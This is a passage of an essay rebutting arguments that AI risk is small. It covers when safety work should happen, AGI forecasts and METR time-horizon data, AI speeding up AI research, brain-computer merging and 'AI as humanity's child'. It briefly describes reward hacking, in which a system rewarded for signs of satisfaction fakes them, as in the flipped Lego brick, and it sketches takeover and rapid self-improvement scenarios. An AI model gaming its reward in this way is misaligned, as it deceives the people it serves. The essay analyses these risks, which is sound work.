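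The example with T and S can account for both benefits of waiting, because better knowledge and more money would shorten the lead time. Suppose that waiting ten years cut every value of S in half. The chance of being unready after waiting would fall from 50% to 35%, which is still higher than the 22.5% from starting at once. Waiting is still worse because there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives in five years, before the better-informed work has begun. If we rule that case out and keep the other two in proportion, the chance of being unready is about 13% whether work starts now or in ten years. So in this example, even a very large gain in efficiency only makes waiting as good as starting now, and only for someone who is sure that AGI won't come early.

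### Which work to do early

People can do some kinds of work early and leave others for later, rather than starting everything now or everything later. The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

Ord agrees with much of what Littman says. He uses the term nearsightedness for the difficulty of telling what form a distant threat will take or what would help, which grows the further off the threat is. A person who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may find that another risk mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

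But he finds that other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen. One is course setting, which means working out whether people are heading in the right direction and changing it if not. Another is lasting improvement in skills, organisations or political influence, since people who improve these early can benefit for longer. A third is growing the movement. An hour spent early on persuading others to join could, he suggests, produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast can damage a movement. Nearsightedness also matters less for skills, influence and money, because people can apply them to whatever the problem turns out to be.

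Some research has to start early because it has many stages and each depends on the one before. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He also accepted that early technical work can be worthwhile if it shows whether a risk is credible or makes a field respectable enough to attract other researchers.

The surveys Ord relied on gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. Twelve of those years have passed. Even if the dates haven't moved, the case is now stronger for the direct research he wanted to leave for later. A distant date never justified putting off that research indefinitely.

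In a note added to his essay, Ord describes an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the same Oxford institute. We don't know when the risk will arrive, extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on this one in future. If AGI comes late, many others will have had time to help, but if it comes early, only the people working now can help, so each person's work makes more difference.

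Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a simple model. He compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives "soon", meaning within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that arrives "later", 20 to 70 years on. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of a little extra work then compares like this:

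value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total work done on it by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that the later case would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

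Cotton-Barratt then built a second model in which work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase permanently. This removes the advantage of the neglected problem, so the comparison depends only on the two probabilities and the amount of work already done on each problem. His colleagues estimated that three times as much had been done on the later problem. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

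These estimates came from a handful of people at one institute, and swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the answer. Even so, neither kind of work came out hundreds of times more valuable than the other, so it would be a mistake to drop either. Ord's "soon" period runs until 2035, so someone who is sure that AGI is decades away from today is describing his "later" case, in which he thought that present work was useful mainly for attracting more of it. Someone who thinks this is only likely should still want some of the work to prepare for an early arrival. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* similarly argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work.

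Cotton-Barratt also noticed that people might neglect the early case even when they accept the argument, because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, then 99 times out of 100 the person who prepared for it will look foolish, and in hindsight the chance will seem to have been zero.

### Why a later date is not a smaller risk

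A sceptic who accepts all this can still hold that most AI researchers should work on other things, that detailed rules for AGI are premature, and that training people and building institutions should come first. A distant date for AGI supports these conclusions, but not the claim that the risk is small. If AGI comes in 2080 instead of 2040, a catastrophe before 2070 is less likely, but the later date is no evidence about what goals the machines will have or whether people can control them. It also has little bearing on misuse, since people can do great harm with AI that falls well short of AGI.

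A distant date is good news because extra time reduces the risk if people spend some of it preparing. That reason can't justify leaving all the preparation until later.

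## "Advanced AI is far away or impossible": what forecasts and measurements show

The argument for waiting also depends on its first premise, that AGI is decades away. Some people go further and say that machines will never reach it, usually because of what they think AI is. Bengio mentions three common versions of this view: AI systems just predict the next word, they cannot have true intelligence, and they will never be conscious.

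### Claims that AI cannot be intelligent

The next-word argument, written out, goes roughly like this:

1. Language models only predict the next word.
2. Predicting words isn't intelligence.
3. Therefore language models will never be intelligent enough to be dangerous.

In line 2, "intelligence" means something like human understanding, but in line 3 it means the ability to get things done. The argument works only if a system without human understanding can't get much done, and nobody has shown that.

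Line 1 is roughly true of how a language model produces its output, one piece of text at a time. But a chess player also makes one move at a time, and we can't judge how good the moves are from that. A system that reliably predicts what follows "48,317 × 2,906 =" must have some way of multiplying.

Line 1 is out of date as a description of training. Developers still start by training a model to predict text, but they then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results such as a program that passes its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A more careful sceptic might say that a system trained to imitate human writing won't get far beyond human ability. That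 worry is reasonable for imitation, but it matters less as developers rely more on other kinds of training.

The claim about "true" intelligence involves the same switch. Bengio accepts it if "true" means human-like, because the risk depends on what a system can do. The survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people confuse recent advances in one part of AI with the enormous difficulty of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Brooks may be right about the difficulty, but the case for AI risk doesn't require sentience, and it requires volition only in the sense that a system makes plans and carries them out.

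The consciousness argument becomes valid if we add the premise that only a conscious system could match people at most cognitive work. But scientists don't understand consciousness well enough to say whether that is true, or whether a machine could be conscious. No human can beat the best chess programs, and hardly anyone thinks those programs are conscious. General ability might be different from chess, but the sceptic would have to explain why. Whether a machine is conscious matters much less for the risk it poses to people than for how people should treat it.

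Few researchers now say that AGI is impossible. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 3.9% thought nobody could build it and 22.3% thought it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll was small, and it defined AGI as any system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

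In the same poll, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is a better reason to expect a long wait. LeCun, the best-known defender of this view, argues that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world and plan badly, and that making them bigger won't lead to human-level intelligence. His argument is about only one route to AGI, and he is working on another. If he is right, extrapolating from today's language models will give dates that are too early. But no one can predict when a breakthrough will come, so needing one is more a reason to be uncertain about the date than to expect a late one.

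### What the forecasts of late 2026 predict

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AGI in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expects it in 2047. The institute surveyed both groups in April and May 2026 and used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times what the human labour would.

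The median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, half of 80%. This estimate is rough because both figures are medians over many people, but it suggests that the chance doesn't reach 50% until some years after 2050.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the edition published in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Respondents to the newest edition answered in December 2024, so the 2042 figure was already 21 months old when it was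 published. About 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year did. Researchers gave a median date of 2098 for when machines could automate every *occupation*, 56 years later than for every *task*. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupations would be left, and the survey paper doesn't fully explain the gap. Quoting only one of these dates can make AGI look close or remote, and people whose answers shift this much probably don't have a settled view of the date.

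Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are among those who expect advanced AI soonest. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over the work of improving AI. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and suspects that some people are overreacting to recent news.

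Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one kind of work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform lawyers, accountants and all other knowledge workers at a limited price. Both forecasts could be right if superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027 and AI took another two decades to outperform people in the other occupations.

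Most people who expect the first event in 2027 don't expect such a long delay, because they think AIs doing research would speed everything else up. Bengio argues that a single trained system as good as the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working without a break, and might take AI from AGI to superintelligence in months. The length of the delay depends heavily on whether this feedback would be strong enough. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. People at the companies see unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on this technology, so it isn't obvious whose view should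 count for more.

Choosing better experts wouldn't settle when advanced AI will arrive. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field.

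### What METR's time horizon measures

The measurement that forecasters use most is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. In its original method, METR then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how fast the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. If β is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

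A model with a one-week horizon therefore completes about half of the METR-style tasks that would take a person a week, but it can't necessarily replace an employee for a week.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 times as long, or between five and six doublings, so at this pace models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months.

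It is much less clear whether that would amount to AGI. The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on the time horizon, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon a system would need before a company preferred it to its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had earlier cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A judgement like this can change a forecast substantially even if the trend in time horizons stays the same.

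A set of tasks also can't measure a model's time horizon once the model completes nearly all of them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long these would take people.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did much worse. When it asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on work that software can check carries over to work that it can't. Choosing a research direction is work that software can't check, and an AI that can't do it well will still need people to tell it what to try.

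### Evidence from inside the companies

The best recent case for slower progress is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released about their own researchers' use of AI to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled, and a specialist can sometimes do the same task up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves a threefold or fourfold gap.

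A gap of this size would delay AGI by only a couple of years if both horizons doubled every few months. More importantly, Naam argues that they don't both double that fast, because he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on long tasks roughly doubled between March and October. Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's published figures suggests that both this result and his claim are right. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates, and the other two come from fitting the curve to those estimates, assuming that tasks in the two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

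| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

AI agents got much better at long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. This pattern deserves more trust than the exact numbers, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and the 80% figures extrapolate well outside the data. Reliability matters more in work where mistakes are hard to spot, since someone has to check everything. Where a researcher can tell at a glance that an attempt failed, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of effort. Success also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run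 finished models.

Toby Ord gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. He argues that recent gains came partly from using far more computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models work longer on each problem. Companies can't keep multiplying that computing power at the same rate, so progress would slow without a source of improvement that needs less of it.

The evidence on the other side is that AI has started to speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when its models improve, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much. As of September 2026, Anthropic had not reported a sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

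METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

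This is the strongest evidence so far for an early date, but it isn't very precise. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

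The pace of progress could also double and then stop increasing, so that progress that would have taken ten years would take five. Cotra's extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in AI making the next one come sooner. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a sceptic, points out that AI systems can already propose and test changes to their own code, but that this is different from a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, which they haven't shown. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and nobody knows whether AI will improve fast enough to make up for it.

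### How good AI forecasts have been

Early forecasts were often far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts had no visible skill at predicting the date, which is a good reason to distrust any confident forecast, whether for 2027 or 2080.

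Recent forecasts of what AI can do have often been too low. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The best language models solved under 7% of it, and the researchers thought that progress would probably need new algorithms as well as bigger models. Professional forecasters that summer expected a score of about 13% by mid-2022, but by then Google's Minerva had scored 50%.

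Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at only 30%. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result would be extraordinary and this report comes from a single newsletter, so it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, AI helped solve a Millennium Prize Problem 14 years before the forecast's 2040 cutoff.

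In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours in about half a year. Their forecast therefore depends on a slowdown, which they may have good reasons to expect.

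Forecasters who follow the field closely have been wrong in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier forecasts had. By April 2026 the group had moved its dates earlier, and in November it moved them earlier still, after METR's report on Anthropic. The group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now thinks has happened. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but dates that move by years within twelve months can't be precise. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters was about right on benchmark scores in 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

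Long timelines are still quite possible. Skill at checkable tasks might not carry over to judgement, LeCun might be right that language models are a dead end, or the money for computing power might run short. But the evidence doesn't support much confidence in a late date, and most people who expect one don't claim to be confident. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive before 2039, if it arrives this century at all. Multiplied by the 80% chance that it does, that is about a 20% chance of AGI before 2039. Some respected experts think AGI is probably decades away, but a 20% chance is much too high for a plan that fails if AGI comes in the 2030s.

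## "We will merge with AI, so it will share our values"

Some people who expect AGI within a few years are fairly relaxed about it because they expect to become part of it. As Harris put it, once people have grafted the machines onto their brains, "we'll essentially become their limbic systems". The limbic system is a group of brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, so the human's wants would direct the machine's thinking. The argument depends on a physical link between brain and computer, unlike the claim that AI will pick up our values from human data or because people made it.

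### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman say

The futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closest to offering the merger as a reassurance. In *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2014 essay for *Time*, he replied to Hawking's warnings partly by pointing out that a billion or two people already had AI in their hands. This is mainly an argument about the spread of power, and it applies equally to phones and implants. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, predicts a physical merger in which nanotechnology extends our brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving us millions of times the computing power we were born with. Kurzweil acknowledges danger in both works. He writes about controlling the peril in the essay, and the book has a chapter called "Peril".

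Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that people who didn't merge with AI might end up as something like its pets. He thought that in a close enough symbiosis, the AI would be part of you, and would relate to your cortex, which does most of the brain's reasoning, much as your cortex relates to your limbic system.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He guessed that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like (quoted in Dazed). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. The Nation (2026) sums up the post as arguing that merging is our best chance of surviving superintelligence. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*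 similarly says it is hard to see how people will keep their grasp on the world without some fusion of man and machine.

Musk and Altman recommend merging with AI because they think AI is dangerous. People who cite them as a reason not to worry treat their proposed remedy as a prediction that it will work.

### The argument written out

To reach the conclusion that there is little or no risk, the argument needs something like this:

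1. People will merge with AI before superintelligence exists, or at the same time.
2. Most powerful AI will be part of a merged person.
3. An AI that merges with a person takes on that person's values.
4. Those values are safe for everyone else.
5. Therefore powerful AI won't act against humanity.

The argument is invalid as it stands, because "most" allows some powerful AI to remain unmerged, and one such system might be enough for a catastrophe. Changing "most" to "all" would fix this, but nobody expects all powerful AI to be merged. It is more plausible to add that merged people could contain whatever AI remained separate.

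The argument also tends to shift between meanings of "merge". Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already started, and Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) explains that he meant phones, social media and search engines. If that counts as merging, it has certainly come before superintelligence. But Altman described phones as controlling us and social media feeds as determining how we feel, which is hardly a case of machines taking on their users' values. A much more intimate kind of merging might make an AI share a person's values, but that hasn't happened yet.

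### Which is likely to come first

Harris's main reply is that a free-standing superintelligence looks easier to build than one joined seamlessly to a brain, which would also require a complete understanding of the brain. Companies and governments that think they are in a race will probably build the easier one first. He also joked that people usually want to settle their safety concerns about a technology before they stick it inside their heads. If we have to know that an AI is safe before we connect it to a brain, we can't rely on the connection to make it safe.

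His reply is strongest against a sudden merger with a finished superintelligence, but proponents often envision a gradual one. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reports. If people connected themselves to modest AI early and kept upgrading, they might stay close to the best stand-alone systems. That would require brain interfaces to improve about as fast as AI.

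Kurzweil doesn't predict that humans will merge with AI before it reaches human level. In his 2005 book, he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an essential merging of humans and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). The jacket of his 2024 book puts superintelligence in the 2030s and a direct connection between brains and AI by 2045. He has elsewhere predicted the first links between brains and the cloud in the 2030s, which would narrow the gap. Altman's dates don't show which he expects first. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) quotes him as saying that most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075, but that range is for when humans either merge with machines *or* are surpassed.

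### Brain implants in late 2026

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, a profile for *LIFE* magazine, Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg. Arbaugh can move a cursor and play chess by thinking, which matters a great deal to someone who used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth.

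In November 2026 Neuralink said it had more than 30 participants and permission from the US regulator to start a pivotal trial, the kind of large study companies run before applying to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. The company has fallen well behind its plans. It told investors to expect 38 users by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026, but it finished 2025 with 19, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table on an enthusiasts' website. Across all companies and laboratories, about 100 people had implants of this general kind in March 2026, according to BCI Intel (2026), an anonymous tracker that may have missed some.

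These people are patients with paralysis or speech loss. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, and that Altman wouldn't want an implant in his own head. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million and hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. The company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

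Even if a working merger takes decades, it could conceivably come before AGI, which the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects in 2050. The merging argument is therefore most plausible for people who expect AI progress to be slow. It is much less reassuring to anyone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, as Kurzweil does.

### How much a person can tell the machine

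Researchers usually measure these interfaces in bits per second. In the common cursor test, a person picks out one target at a time from a grid of N, and the rate is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

With 1,025 targets, each correct choice is worth 10 bits, so one correct choice a second gives 10 bits per second.

In 2017, Stanford researchers reported rates between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second for three people with earlier implants, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second in a post on 2 October 2026. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, gives the company's previous record as 10.39 and warns that laboratories measure these rates differently. For comparison, Tesla North's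 *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse. The figure for speech comes from a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who found that people convey information at about the same rate in all of them.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Best of the three Stanford participants, 2017 | 3.7 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8–10 |
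| Neuralink's record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Ordinary speech | about 39 |

The best implant result is about three times what it was nine years earlier, but a healthy person can already tell a computer more by talking to it. This comparison is rough, because choosing targets and speaking are different tasks. Implants that decode speech have also made impressive progress. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with the paralysing disease ALS who used one daily for two years. But that implant restores an ability most people already have.

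Suppose the AI half of a merged system faces 1,000 yes-or-no choices a second. At 11.32 bits per second, the person can decide about 1% of them, and even at the speed of speech only about 4%. The AI has to decide the rest by itself.

A merged person could still be in control even if the AI made most of the decisions. The head of a large company makes very few of its decisions, and a single bit is enough to say "stop". But she relies on employees who understand what she wants and mostly try to do it. A merged person would similarly rely on the AI to fill in everything they hadn't specified, in the way they would have wanted. Getting an AI to do that is the alignment problem, so the merger only works if somebody has already largely solved it.

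Faster hardware might help. Musk said in 2024 that he expected Neuralink to beat the existing record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". *Think Fast*, from the implant company Paradromics, claims over 200 bits per second, but that is for the company's own device on its own benchmark, and nobody has shown that a person can express intentions that quickly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second across a wide range of tasks, and predicts that a brain implant wouldn't let Musk communicate his thoughts much faster. If this is right, the limit is in the person, and better electrodes won't raise the rate much.

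Neuralink's device decodes the movements a person intends to make, so it picks up very little of what they care about. To steer a superintelligence, the person would also need to understand what it was doing, which requires a great deal of information to flow *into* the brain.

### Whether the AI would be part of your mind

Defenders of merging could say that channels are beside the point, because a merged AI would be part of you rather than a separate thing that you give orders to. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known account of how something outside the brain could be part of a mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, just as Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and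 Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

Clark and Chalmers count only some handy objects as part of your mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and automatically trusts what he reads. He also wrote down each entry because he had consciously accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure whether this was necessary. They don't require the object to be inside the skull, and an implant that is inside it can still fail their test.

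If Otto used an AI instead of the notebook, it would search, by methods he can't inspect, for ways to achieve a goal that its training happened to produce. It would always be there and easy to consult, and after a few good months he would act on its advice without thinking. But he would never have accepted its goal, and most of what it told him would be new. If earlier acceptance is necessary, the AI isn't part of Otto's mind, even if it is wired to his brain. If earlier acceptance isn't necessary, the AI may well be part of his mind, but then part of his mind has a goal that he doesn't share. This can already happen with an addiction, which is part of a person's mind and can work against almost everything else they want.

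Developers might try to avoid the problem by training the AI on its owner's brain signals and rewarding it whenever the owner seemed satisfied. This could give it better information about what the person wants than their words would. But a system rewarded for signs of satisfaction can learn to produce those signs without doing what the person wants, like the system that flipped its Lego brick over instead of stacking it. An AI connected to the owner's brain might be able to produce the feeling of satisfaction directly.

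### Who would be steering

Musk's comparison with the limbic system suggests that the simpler part can stay in control, since people spend much of their time using their cortexes to pursue food, sex and comfort. But people also diet and use contraception, so the limbic system has only partial control. The limbic system and cortex also grow from the same genes and die together, which gives them a shared stake that a person and an AI may not have. Kurzweil's virtual neurons, for example, would run in the cloud and could presumably keep running after their owner died.

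The difference in ability between a human and an AI could also be far larger than the one between cortex and limbic system. Harris imagines an AI no smarter than a good university research team but a million times faster, because electronic circuits switch about a million times faster than biochemical ones. At that speed, the AI would do more than eleven days of thinking for every second its human partner took. Circuit speed is a crude guide to thinking speed, and today's models are nowhere near this ratio, but even a much smaller ratio would leave the person approving plans they had no time to understand. In chess, human-computer teams used to beat the best computers playing alone, but the programs have since improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

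If a merged worker is slower than the AI alone and does no better work, employers will tend to use the AI alone. The premise that most powerful AI will be merged with people then becomes hard to believe.

### Whose values an extension serves

Even a perfect merger would only give an AI the values of the person it had merged with. An AI merged with a dictator or a terrorist would share that person's values. Merging would therefore prevent misuse only if nobody with access to the technology wanted to do serious harm.

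Kurzweil's point that many people have AI is a better answer here. If billions of people have AI of similar power, none of them can easily dominate the others, and they can work together against anyone who tries. This is a real reason to doubt that one person or machine will take over, but it depends on defence keeping up with attack, which may not happen for some weapons. If one person in a million would release an engineered disease, giving a billion people the means to make one would produce about a thousand potential attackers. People with AI on their phones also don't necessarily control it, since a handful of companies run most of the powerful models and can change them or cut off access. In the *Time* essay, Kurzweil said that the most important thing to work on was human governance and social institutions.

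Merging might still help some people keep pace with AI for a while, and people who can follow more of what an AI is doing would be better at supervising it. That is a good reason to fund research on merging. But merging provides no assurance about the values of an AI that runs in a data centre without being connected to anyone's brain, as practically all powerful AI does today. If such a system were misaligned, people with networked implants could even be more exposed to it than people without them.

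## "AI is made from us, so it will share our values"

People build AI and train it largely on what other people wrote, and many find that reassuring in itself. Some say that AI will be humanity's descendant. Others say that it will pick up our values from our writing and our corrections, much as a child does.

### AI as humanity's child

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this idea its best-known name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to surpass people and take their place, and he was cheerful about it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has more recently argued that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. As a reason not to worry, the argument goes roughly like this:

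1. Advanced AI will be humanity's child.
2. It is good for children to take over from their parents.
3. Therefore advanced AI is nothing to worry about.

The conclusion doesn't follow if the worry is that people will die or lose control of their future. Both premises could be true of an AI that killed everyone now alive. Children usually take over because their parents grow old, and a farmer who is glad to leave the farm to his daughter would feel differently if she planned to kill him.

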